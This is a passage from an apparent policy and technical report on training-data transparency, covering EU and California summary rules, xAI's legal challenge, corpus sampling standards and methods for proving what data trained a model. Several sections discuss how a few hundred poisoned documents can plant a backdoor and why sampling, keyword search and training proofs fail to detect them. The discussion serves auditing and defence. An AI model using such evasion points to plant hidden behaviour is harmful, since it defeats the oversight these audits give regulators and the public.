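OpenAI states that the summary covers GPT-6 Astra and every later release of the model. The Commission lets several versions share a summary only if the contents would be identical and the provider specifies which versions it covers. OpenAI had not yet finished the later releases when it made this statement, so it could not have checked that their summaries would be identical.

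At least two of its answers could easily go out of date. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date, which would be wrong for any later release trained on newer data. It also says it did not train the model on people's interactions with that model, as one would expect before a launch. That answer would change if OpenAI later trained an update on ChatGPT users' conversations with GPT-6 Astra.

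GPT-6.2 Astra was in use by November 2026, but it does not appear on *GPAI Training Transparency*, a page where the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin tracks these summaries. The page lists the September summary for GPT-6 Astra, but it does not include GPT-6.2 Astra among either the summaries the lab has found or those it considers missing. The lab may not have got to it yet, or OpenAI may regard the September summary as covering the new model. That would be legitimate if GPT-6.2 continues the training of GPT-6 and none of the answers has changed. If OpenAI pre-trained GPT-6.2 from scratch, the model needs its own summary. Nobody outside the company can tell from the version number whether OpenAI continued the earlier training or started again.

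#### Doubling the corpus

Suppose that GPT-6 Astra's corpus contains 20 trillion tokens (OpenAI doesn't publish the figure) and that OpenAI doubles it for the next release. It could do this without collecting anything new, by filtering less strictly. The early filters for Olmo 3 kept 15.4 percent of the web documents. A developer with a similar pipeline could keep 30.8 percent and get twice as many documents from the same crawls.

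The amount of text would double from 20 trillion tokens to 40 trillion, but the summary would still list it as "more than 10 trillion". The collection dates would stay the same because the web pages are the same age. The text would still come from Common Crawl and the same categories of website, and OpenAI would still filter it "for quality and safety". OpenAI could publish the same seven-page summary again and change only the model's name and the date it went on sale.

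Many of the answers would survive other changes too:

| Field | OpenAI's answer | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | Shrinking the corpus to 10 trillion or less |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Adding another public dataset big enough to name |
| Licensed data | "Other" | Hard to say |
| Crawler | GPTBot | Using another crawler |
| Main domains | Categories of website | Crawling a new category |
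| Products that supplied user data | Products "such as" ChatGPT and Codex | Possibly nothing |
| Models that generated data | "Including" GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | Possibly nothing |
| Latest collection date | 6 August 2026 | Adding any newer data |

The form's 3 percent threshold for naming public datasets can also suggest a change that never took place. For example, if a provider's public text totals 15 trillion tokens, a dataset of 600 billion tokens makes up 4 percent of it, so the provider names the dataset. If the provider then doubles its public text to 30 trillion tokens and keeps this dataset as it is, the share falls to 2 percent and the name can disappear from the list. Someone comparing the two summaries would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the provider had deleted the dataset.

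### Grading the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade these summaries. They broke the EU form into 242 checks. For example, they split the field for the provider's name and contact details into two checks. An evaluator gives each check 1 point, half a point or nothing, then multiplies the score by a weight that reflects how important the information is. A second person verifies the scores.

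The result is two grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness. Transparency depends on whether the answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness depends on how easily people can find and understand the document, which they need to do before they can exercise their rights.

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller or more open developers, plus a similar document from Microsoft without the official title. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 92.9 percent for transparency and 97.1 percent for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33.3 and 24.5 percent. In answer to a question about whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations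 pertaining to personal information".

Small differences between the scores don't mean much. A plain average of the eight section scores for Apertus gives 95.2 percent for transparency, about two points more than the published total. The method also favours developers with little to disclose. The form requires few details about licensed data, and Bria AI, which trained its image model only on such data, received an A for usefulness. The evaluators worked only from the documents, so even an A+ doesn't show that a summary is true.

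The large companies published their summaries as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that by 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the lab had found 39 summaries and thought that about 20 were missing. Most of those it found earned about a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. The lab often found them only by accident. OpenAI, for example, had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its other model documentation.

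The lab also found faults in the summaries of several companies besides OpenAI. Most providers that used Common Crawl didn't state which version they used, and none named the websites they had crawled. Mistral didn't identify its crawler, which makes it hard for website owners to block. Google used one document for a whole family of models, even where it had trained them in considerably different ways. The lab also objected to wording such as Anthropic's statement that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, which leaves readers to guess when the rest was collected.

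The lab's most recent count is 80 summaries found and 46 missing. Some of the increase comes from old models. Microsoft published 12 of the 16 summaries still waiting for a grade, and several of those are for early versions of Phi. But there has also been some real progress among Chinese providers. In August the lab could find a summary from only one, MiniMax, and it has since graded documents from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The 46 missing summaries include 14 for Google models, though the lab calls this list preliminary, and Google might argue that its family documents cover some of those models.

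The GPT-6 Astra summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta has scored above a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness. Only Pleias, a small French developer of open models, received an A+ for both. A company that already publishes its training data loses nothing by describing it, so the grades probably depend more on commercial incentives than on how hard the form is to complete.

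The companies' own incentives may also explain why voluntary openness has done no better. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, reports that training data was still among the most opaque subjects in the December 2025 edition, particularly how companies acquire it. Orr points to copyright lawsuits as one reason. A company that publicly names a source may give evidence to people who later sue it.

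### The case against disclosure

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, has made the fullest case against these laws. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. In its complaint, it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

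#### Trade secrets

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has recognised that a trade secret can be property. Sokhansanj explains that the outcome of such a claim depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect to keep the information secret when it developed it. AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022, though the state enacted it more than two and a half years later. This helps xAI's case, because a company that chose its training data in 2022 had no reason to expect that it would have to describe that data.

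Publishing summaries of training data could plausibly help a developer's competitors. Developers train many small models to learn which sources are worth using, and a rival that knew could skip that work. According to Popular AI, xAI argues in its reply brief that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect. A vendor's name might be enough, since a rival could buy the same data. AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets, whereas California's SB 53 lets companies redact them from what they publish.

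But California points out that xAI hasn't identified any secret it would have to reveal. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their California summaries without apparent harm, and Sokhansanj thinks xAI's claim would become much weaker if the state accepted summaries as general as theirs. xAI has also published summaries in the EU. The AI Accountability Lab gave the one for Grok 4.5 a C for usefulness, slightly better than OpenAI's grade for GPT-6 Astra. A high-level summary in California seems unlikely to reveal secrets that the EU's more detailed form didn't, unless California demands something that the EU doesn't.

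#### Compelled speech

xAI also argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. American courts are strict about some compelled speech and lenient about the rest, so much of the dispute is over which test applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling interest and a rule that closely fits it. California regards the summaries as facts about a product, like a label, for which the test is easier to pass.

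In its appeal, xAI dismisses the state's interest as "consumer curiosity" (MLex, *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court*, 2026). Bonta replied that the information helps consumers choose between models, and called this "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). Bonta's argument is sound in principle, but the summaries published so far don't support it well. Learning that two competitors both used public, licensed, user and synthetic data gives a consumer no basis for choosing between them.

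The law's supporters may also not get the information they want from it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has removed it. But AB 2013 requires developers to state only whether they cleaned their data and for what purpose. A developer could truthfully write that it filtered the data for safety, as OpenAI does in its EU summary, without mentioning weapons.

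#### Vagueness

The third objection is that a company can't tell what the law requires. This is a fair complaint, since the statute never defines "high-level", but it is hard to reconcile with the claim about trade secrets. If a few general sentences are enough, the law doesn't force companies to reveal any secrets. xAI would presumably answer that the state could accept general sentences now and demand more later, and California has done little to rule that out. xAI posted a partial disclosure on 30 December, and the state declined to say that it wouldn't take action against the company. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the court therefore let xAI sue.

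#### What the courts have decided

In January 2026, xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop California from enforcing the law against it during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March. He criticised xAI for its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a moderately strict legal test.

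This was a narrow win for California. Bernal also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). To get an injunction, however, a company has to show that it is likely to win, not just that it could.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the argument on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and developers still have to comply in the meantime. Its ruling will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, because the lower court has paused the rest of the case.

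Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fears that the judges' reasoning could undermine other disclosure laws even if xAI loses. If the judges applied strict scrutiny to factual statements about AI products, companies could use the same argument against SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

### The choices behind the data

Orr makes a different complaint, that even a complete list of sources would show what a company used but not why it chose that material or what it rejected. Companies such as OpenAI and Google run their own crawlers, for example, and outsiders don't know how those crawlers find and prioritise new pages. Research on web crawlers has found that these methods can favour older, well-linked English-language pages from institutions. Two companies could therefore both describe their sources as "publicly available web content" but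 have very different corpora.

Orr also argues that dataset documentation makes the process look tidier than it was. Staff make many decisions on the spot and revise them later, but the documentation presents them as a straightforward sequence. Readers can't see that the company had other options, so they have little to object to.

The criticism fits what developers report about their own work. For example, the PDFs reached the Olmo 3 team late, and an outsider who saw only the final proportions of the training data would not know that timing had influenced them.

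AB 2013 does require developers to give some reasons, including how the datasets further the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data. But developers could cite "quality and safety" to justify almost any filter. They would give a more useful answer by naming the specific decision, such as raising the quality threshold, which removed half of the forum posts. Companies that log who approved each change and why already have this information. They may be unwilling to publish it, and it is closer to a real trade secret than the name of a public dataset is.

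Orr also may undervalue plain facts about what the training data contains. A Polish newspaper that finds its domain on a list can complain, block the crawler or ask for a licence, whatever the company's reasons for using its content. No provider had published such a list by August 2026, although the EU's form has a field for one.

### Comparing one summary with the next

Current summaries let an outsider see that a company has started using a new kind of source, but little else. The AI Accountability Lab found that the separate summaries Anthropic and Mistral publish for models in the same family often differ in important ways, so they are worth comparing. A reader could notice a new crawler, a first use of synthetic data or a new product that supplies user conversations.

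The developer's next EU summary would not show most of the changes in the worked example. The latest collection date would move forward, which shows that something is new but not what. The new web text would not show up because it comes from Common Crawl, which the developer has already named, and the total stays in the top size range. If the developer had answered "Other" to the question on licences, removing the archive would not change the summary either.

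California's summary might reveal slightly more, but only if the developer chose to list each dataset separately, with the date it was first used. The summary would then include a line for the car-maintenance file, and an alert reader could ask who wrote the answers.

A few small changes to the EU form would help. Providers could name the Common Crawl releases they used, which are already public. If the top of each size range were twice the bottom, such as 10 to 20 trillion tokens and 20 to 40 trillion, any provider that doubled its corpus would move to a new range. The most valuable addition would be a field for what the provider has added, removed or reweighted since the previous version. Providers would probably resist giving exact shares, but they could report, for example, that a source had grown or shrunk by more than a quarter, without revealing its size.

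Comparing summaries also requires the old versions, which AB 2013 doesn't oblige developers to keep online. Blankvoort and colleagues saved a PDF of every document they graded in case its provider changed it, and anyone who wants to follow a company's summaries over several years should do the same.

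## Inspecting the data and proving that the records are true

Saved summaries let an outsider see when a company changes its account of its training data, but not whether the account is accurate. Staff make mistakes, vendors mislabel files, and a company that fears copyright lawsuits has a reason to leave sources out. A regulator or auditor needs the company's cooperation to check the account.

An auditor with access to the files can establish much of what the corpus contains. It is far harder to show that the developer trained the model on those files and nothing else, because the finished weights don't include a list of the data used to train them.

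### Sampling the corpus

China has set out in detail how to inspect a corpus. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It has the same 5 percent limit on illegal or harmful content as the 2024 requirements, and providers must apply the limit to each source twice, before they collect the data and again before they train on it. An appendix describes two tests for the corpus as a whole:

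- People check at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must pass.
- Software checks at least 10 percent of the data, using methods such as keywords and classifiers, and at least 98 percent must pass.

The standard mainly addresses 29 kinds of content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy. It is a recommended standard, and its appendix is only "for reference", but the standard supports the filings that providers of public AI services make to the authorities. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

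The precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the corpus, so a sample of 4,000 documents can be enough to test a corpus of 5 billion. If 5 percent of the documents in the corpus are bad, the sample will contain 200 bad ones on average. The standard allows only 160, so the corpus has less than a 1 in 500 chance of passing. A corpus with 3 percent bad documents will almost always pass. One person who spent a minute on each document could check the sample in two weeks.

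If the reviewers find no bad documents at all, they can calculate how many might remain:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Here p is the share of bad documents in the corpus and n is the number of documents in the sample. The left-hand side is the chance that the sample contains no bad documents. When n is 4,000, p is about 0.00075. The reviewers can therefore be 95 percent confident that less than 0.075 percent of the corpus is bad. A corpus of 5 billion documents could still contain up to about 3.7 million bad ones.

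Random sampling is close to useless for finding a few hundred poisoned documents, which were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If 250 of 5 billion documents are poisoned, a sample of 4,000 has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing one (4,000 × 250 ÷ 5 billion). For a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one, reviewers would have to read about 60 million documents. At a minute each, that would take one person around 500 years of full-time work.

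The software test covers far more text, but a corpus containing the 250 documents could still pass it. A 10 percent sample would include about 25 of them, and the software would have to recognise those. Even if it did, about 25 failures would be far below the 10 million that the standard allows in a sample of 500 million.

Sampling is good for measuring proportions, such as the share of text in each language, the share that contains personal details, or the error rate of a filter. Reviewers can also use it to test the developer's manifest. Under the Chinese standard, they take at least 1,000 items that the provider collected itself and look for a record of where and when it collected them. They also check 100 items for material whose owners had forbidden its collection, and must find none. A clean result is weak evidence, since as much as 3 percent of the material could still be off limits.

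If the developer knows which documents the auditor will read, it can alter them first. The developer should therefore hand over the corpus's Merkle root, a single hash that changes if any document does, before the auditor picks documents at random. The developer then supplies each chosen document with the hashes that connect it to the root.

### Searching for something in particular

An auditor who knows what to look for can use a computer to search every document instead of a sample. The auditor can look for a newspaper's domain, a passage from a novel, or the hash of a file that the developer promised to delete. The Chinese standard describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which providers update at least once a week.

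Producers of dangerous data could make such searches easier by embedding "canary tokens", unique strings of characters, in their datasets, as Hausenloy and colleagues suggest. Anyone who searched a corpus for the string would find every copy that still contained it. They also propose that developers above a certain threshold disclose their pre-training and fine-tuning datasets to a third-party evaluator, who could run these searches without publishing the data.

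Auditors should sample small, influential files separately. In the worked example, a random sample of 4,000 documents from the whole corpus would almost certainly miss the file of 6,000 answers about car maintenance. But if a mechanic read 60 answers from that file and found no mistakes, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent were wrong. If most of the answers were wrong, the mechanic would probably know within minutes.

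The Chinese standard takes a similar approach to examples that teach a model specific tasks. Providers sample each batch by hand and redo any batch in which they find inaccurate content. They also can't use commercial data unless the seller can provide commitments and supporting material about its source, quality and safety. That rule would probably exclude the car-maintenance file, since the vendor refuses to name the model that wrote it.

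Auditors can search only for what they know how to describe, so they can't search for a backdoor's trigger phrase if they don't know it, though software that flags gibberish might find crudely poisoned data. Neither searching nor sampling would have revealed the preferences that a teacher model passed to its student through number sequences, because the sequences contained no visible sign of them.

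### Proof of training data, step by step

A developer could pass every inspection and still have trained the model on other files. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) defined the problem of *proof of training data*, which is how a developer can convince a verifier that it trained a model on the data it declared. A government that checked every model by repeating its whole training run would need as much computing power as all the developers together. The paper instead proposes checking the whole run with tests that need less computing power, and fully repeating only small parts of it.

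1. Before training, the developer hashes every document and combines the hashes, along with a number of its own choosing, into a *seed*, the starting value for a random-number generator.
2. The generator sets the model's starting weights and the order in which it will see the documents.
3. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, as most developers already do. The training between two copies is a segment.
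4. After training, the developer gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and the saved weights.
5. The verifier recalculates the seed and checks that it produces the same starting weights and document order.
6. The verifier tests the saved weights on a small sample of documents from every segment.
7. The verifier repeats the training for a few segments, including any that look suspicious, and compares the results with the developer's.

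The seed commits the developer to one dataset. If the developer changed a single character of the data afterwards, the seed would change too, and the documents would be in a different order that no longer matched the saved weights. This prevents a developer from training the model first and inventing an acceptable dataset to explain it.

The test in step 6 relies on a model's tendency to remember briefly what it has just read:

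M = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on document d)

A low loss means a good prediction, so M is high when the model predicts document d unusually well. Choi and colleagues found that M jumps in the first saved copy after the model trains on d, and then fades. If the developer invented a segment or skipped much of its data, the jump is missing or too small.

In step 7, the verifier starts from the saved weights at the beginning of a segment, A, and trains on the declared data. It then compares its own result, V, with the weights the developer reported, B:

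difference = ‖V − B‖ ÷ ½(‖V − A‖ + ‖B − A‖)

The double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. The formula divides the gap between the two results by the average distance that training moved the weights. If the developer reported the segment honestly, the formula gives a small number but rarely zero, because chips round their calculations in slightly different ways. The verifier has to choose a tolerance that balances the risk of accusing honest developers against the risk of missing dishonest ones.

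#### Cost and accuracy

Choi and colleagues ran their main tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. Checking the seed and testing 1 percent of the documents would take about 1.3 percent of the computing power used for training. That figure excludes step 7, and repeating a single segment of this run would add another 5.6 percent.

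The tests detected records with invented segments and records that joined two separate training runs. They also detected cases where the developer had left out 5 percent of a segment's data.

Undeclared additions are harder to catch because the verifier can't run the memory test on documents it doesn't know about. Repeating a segment of the training revealed extra text of the same kind when that text made up 50 percent of the segment, and computer code when it made up 5 percent. Smaller additions can go undetected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, which are two of the main reasons for wanting such a test.

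The method therefore gives fairly good evidence that a developer used the data it listed and much weaker evidence that it used nothing else. It suits routine data updates, because a developer can calculate a new seed for each large new dataset and continue training. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where much of the data doesn't exist until the model produces it. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run and sees all of the developer's data, code and weights.

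Even a perfect proof would show only that the record is true, not that the data is safe. If an ordinary Common Crawl release contained 250 poisoned documents, a developer that trained on them could still produce a valid proof that it had done so.

### Newer methods based on rerunning

Different chips round numbers differently, which has long made it hard to check training by rerunning it. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much honest runs differ across ten types of graphics processor and set the tolerance accordingly. The method compares gradients, the adjustments that training calculates for each weight, because later training steps can hide differences in the weights. With fixed settings, it wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of honest results, and it caught every kind of cheating tested. It increased computation by 14.3 percent.

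Su and colleagues designed the method for a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model and wants to know that the company followed instructions. This customer has an easier task than a regulator, because the customer supplied the data and knows what should be in it. The method also depends on a committee with an honest majority, and it doesn't keep the data private during a dispute.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses undeclared data more directly. Its software records every update to the weights, with a hash of the data in that update and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. Each record also includes a hash of the previous record. The software then repeats a random 1 percent of the updates to check that the declared data produces the recorded result.

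If undeclared data affects k updates, the chance that at least one of them is among those repeated is:

1 − 0.99ᵏ

The chance of detection is about 92 percent if 250 undeclared documents are spread across 250 different updates, but only 1 percent if the undeclared data is in a single update. In their experiments, Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly through training, and the detection rates closely matched their theory.

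The record can show either that a developer trained on a text or that it didn't, which makes the record more useful to a publisher than Choi and colleagues' method. But it covers only exact text, so a developer could truthfully say that an article was absent even if the corpus contained an AI model's paraphrase of it.

Liu and Sharma tested models with between 100 million and 2.02 billion parameters. Training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. They measured this on two graphics processors, whereas Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*).

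Liu and Sharma's method relies on a disguised program on the developer's own machine to sign the records. Its biggest weakness is the assumption that the developer can't forge, copy or alter what this program does. That may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of academic models, which Liu and Sharma have also built, but it is a lot to assume about a large company with skilled engineers and billions of dollars at stake.

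### Proofs that keep the data secret

Developers are unlikely to hand their whole corpus to a verifier if they can avoid it. A *zero-knowledge proof* would let them convince the verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, by Garg, Goel and colleagues, gave the first formal account of such a proof for training.

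The developer first publishes short fingerprints of the data and weights, which commit it to both. It then rewrites the training calculations as equations between whole numbers. The verifier sends random challenges, and if any equation is false, the developer's answers will almost certainly be inconsistent.

Most of the work in training a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how a procedure called *sumcheck* proves that such a sum is correct. Each round of challenge and response halves the number of terms, so a sum with a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The verifier does little work, but the developer must process all the remaining terms in every round.

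The main practical difficulty with these proofs is the computation and memory they need. AI chips are fast because they use short, approximate numbers, but the proofs need exact arithmetic, often with much longer numbers. The developer also has to account for every intermediate result. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fits on one processor only because the software handles the model one layer at a time.

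Researchers have proved actual training steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues report that the VeriLoRA system takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on to the model, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself takes.

Proving how a model was trained is slow but feasible for a small dataset. The 6,000 car-maintenance answers contain 3 million tokens. If each step covered about 2,000 tokens, a developer could prove the fine-tuning of a 13-billion-parameter model in about four days on one processor. With the same overhead, the proof for a three-month pre-training run would take about 250 years on the same hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate for large-scale training that was 500 times worse.

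*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs hide the data and weights but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. The proofs also show only that the developer used the dataset it committed to, not where that dataset came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) argues that verifying training has little value without credible claims about the data.

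#### Proving less

Some researchers have reduced the computation these proofs need by proving something narrower. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that proving the full training process would take too much computation to be practical for large language models. In their scheme, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. For the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model and a text of 512 tokens, the proof took 131 seconds. The computation needed doesn't depend on how long the developer trained the model.

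This is useful for checking a claim about performance, because the developer can't tune the model to questions it hasn't seen. But it tells an auditor almost nothing about the training data. An auditor could submit a newspaper article and find that the model predicts it suspiciously well, but that is a form of membership inference and is just as uncertain.

A system called ZkAudit comes closer to what a data auditor needs. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer commits to the dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later query the committed dataset and weights. A regulator could in principle find out how many documents came from a certain website without seeing any of them. But the developer must first produce the proof of training, which nobody can afford to do for a large model.

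#### A plan for frontier models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs of training take so much computing because they try to cover every calculation, and that random checks would be enough. In their design, the developer commits to its dataset, starting weights and training procedure in advance. During training, its processors hash selected intermediate results, and devices on the network cables record the traffic between machines. An auditor then picks training steps at random. The developer repeats them and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the results match the earlier records.

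This would add an estimated 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the processors give identical results every time. The estimate excludes the cost of producing the proofs.

Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype is about 36 months away and list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet work for many of today's leading models because it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

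*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also relies on network recordings and random checks. Its preferred check is to repeat the computation in a sealed facility with no outside connection, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature. This order seems more practical because a sealed facility doesn't require a breakthrough in mathematics, though the parties would have to agree on who runs it.

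### Attestation by secure hardware

A developer can also keep its data secret by training inside a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a chip that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier can use this signed statement, called an *attestation*, to check which program is running.

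For an attestation to identify the training data, the program would also have to hash each batch before training on it and sign the resulting log. A verifier who had checked the program's code and trusted the chip could then rely on the log without seeing the data. If every stage of training ran this way, the log would show what data the developer used and that it used no other data.

The slowdown from training on secure processors used to look prohibitive. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that training on four secure processors took 8.68 times as long on average as training without the security features, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Processors constantly exchange gradients during training, and the secure version has to encrypt every message. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the slowdown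 for GPT-2-XL to about three times.

The performance loss is much smaller on newer hardware. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of 10 to 13 percent when training models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters on eight of NVIDIA's B200 processors. Part of the improvement may come from a difference in method, because Lee and colleagues had to imitate the encryption in software on older chips. Even so, a developer could plausibly accept a loss of this size.

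Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company. They used a single machine, whereas a frontier training run connects thousands, and they did not measure the overhead of attestation or the traffic between machines. They also assumed the hardware was secure, but Su and colleagues cite recent work in which AI programs on trusted hardware were still exposed to attacks through the chip's design or the host computer.

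A developer without the newest chips could still protect a small part of the process. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a method in which ordinary graphics processors do the heavy calculations and a secure processor repeats a random selection of them. The paper applies this method to a privacy technique, but it could also work for data records.

Trusting the manufacturer may be the harder problem between countries. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that only a handful of companies make these chips, so a government would have to trust a foreign firm's design and supply chain. They expect chips built specially for verification to take six to ten years. Trust is less of an obstacle for an EU regulator checking a company that already runs on NVIDIA hardware than it would be for a treaty between the United States and China.

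### Which claims a developer can prove today

No developer can currently prove that it trained a frontier model on a listed dataset, and none can prove that it used nothing else. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no technical means of checking such claims existed and that enforcement rested on developers' own reports. The methods that researchers have tested so far have worked only on much smaller models or on part of the problem:

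| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost | Evidence about the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory tests and reruns (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters for the memory test, 124 million for the rest | 1.3% of training, plus reruns | Good for listed data, weak for undeclared data |
| Signed record of every update (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time | Covers both, if nobody can forge the signing program |
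| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the original step | Shows that each proven step used the committed data |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens | Almost none |
| Secure hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | About 43 billion | 10–13% | None without a signed data log, which they did not test |

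A developer that opened its systems to an auditor could still provide useful evidence that it had used the listed data. Choi and colleagues found that the memory effect grew stronger with model size, so their test might work on a frontier model, though no one has published such a trial. Proving that the developer used nothing else would be much harder. It would require an unbroken record from the random starting weights to the released model, including reinforcement learning, and a single unrecorded fine-tuning run would break that record.

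Companies can prove smaller claims. For example, a company that fine-tuned a public 13-billion-parameter model on the car-maintenance answers could prove which file it used for fine-tuning, even though the original developer could not prove how it had pre-trained the model.

Frontier developers could also preserve evidence for later checks. Before each training run, a developer could file the Merkle root of its corpus with a regulator. It could then keep the seeds, the order of the data and some of the weights saved during the run. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so a hundred copies would need about as much storage as the text of a 20-trillion-token corpus. If a dispute arose years later, an auditor could rerun the disputed segments of the run, provided someone had also kept hardware that could reproduce them.

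## Watching the updated model from outside

A publisher, researcher or small regulator who can't inspect the training data can still send prompts to the model and study its replies. They can use the replies to estimate whether a particular text was in the training data, check whether the company has changed the model since last month, and find out whether the change made it behave worse.

### Was this document in the corpus?

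Membership inference means estimating from a model's responses whether a given item was in its training corpus. The simplest test uses the model's loss on the document:

loss(d) = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in document d, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i, given the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss on documents in the corpus, so the tester picks a cut-off and guesses that any document with a loss below it was in the corpus.

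The flaw is that some text, such as a standard software licence, is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on that particular copy. Better tests therefore compare the model with a second one, called a reference model. If both predict the document well, it is probably just easy text. If only the first does, it may have memorised the document.

Researchers usually score these tests by their AUC, which is the chance that a test ranks a random document from the corpus above a random document from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Several studies reported scores of about 0.8, but *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains why those scores were misleading. The studies treated documents from before the model's data cut-off as members of the corpus and later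 ones as non-members. A test could then score well by picking up mentions of new people and events in the later documents, without detecting any memory of individual documents. In controlled comparisons without this difference, the same kinds of test often did only slightly better than guessing.

That left open whether the tests were weak or the task was hard. To find out, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on random halves of a large set of web pages. For any page, some of the models had trained on it and others hadn't, so the researchers knew what loss to expect in each case. Their test, the likelihood ratio attack, compares the two:

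Λ(d) = p(loss on d, if the model trained on d) ÷ p(loss on d, if it didn't)

A value above 1 suggests that the example was in the training data. Even with 128 reference models for each attack, the highest AUC under normal training conditions was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. For the largest model, it was only 0.553.

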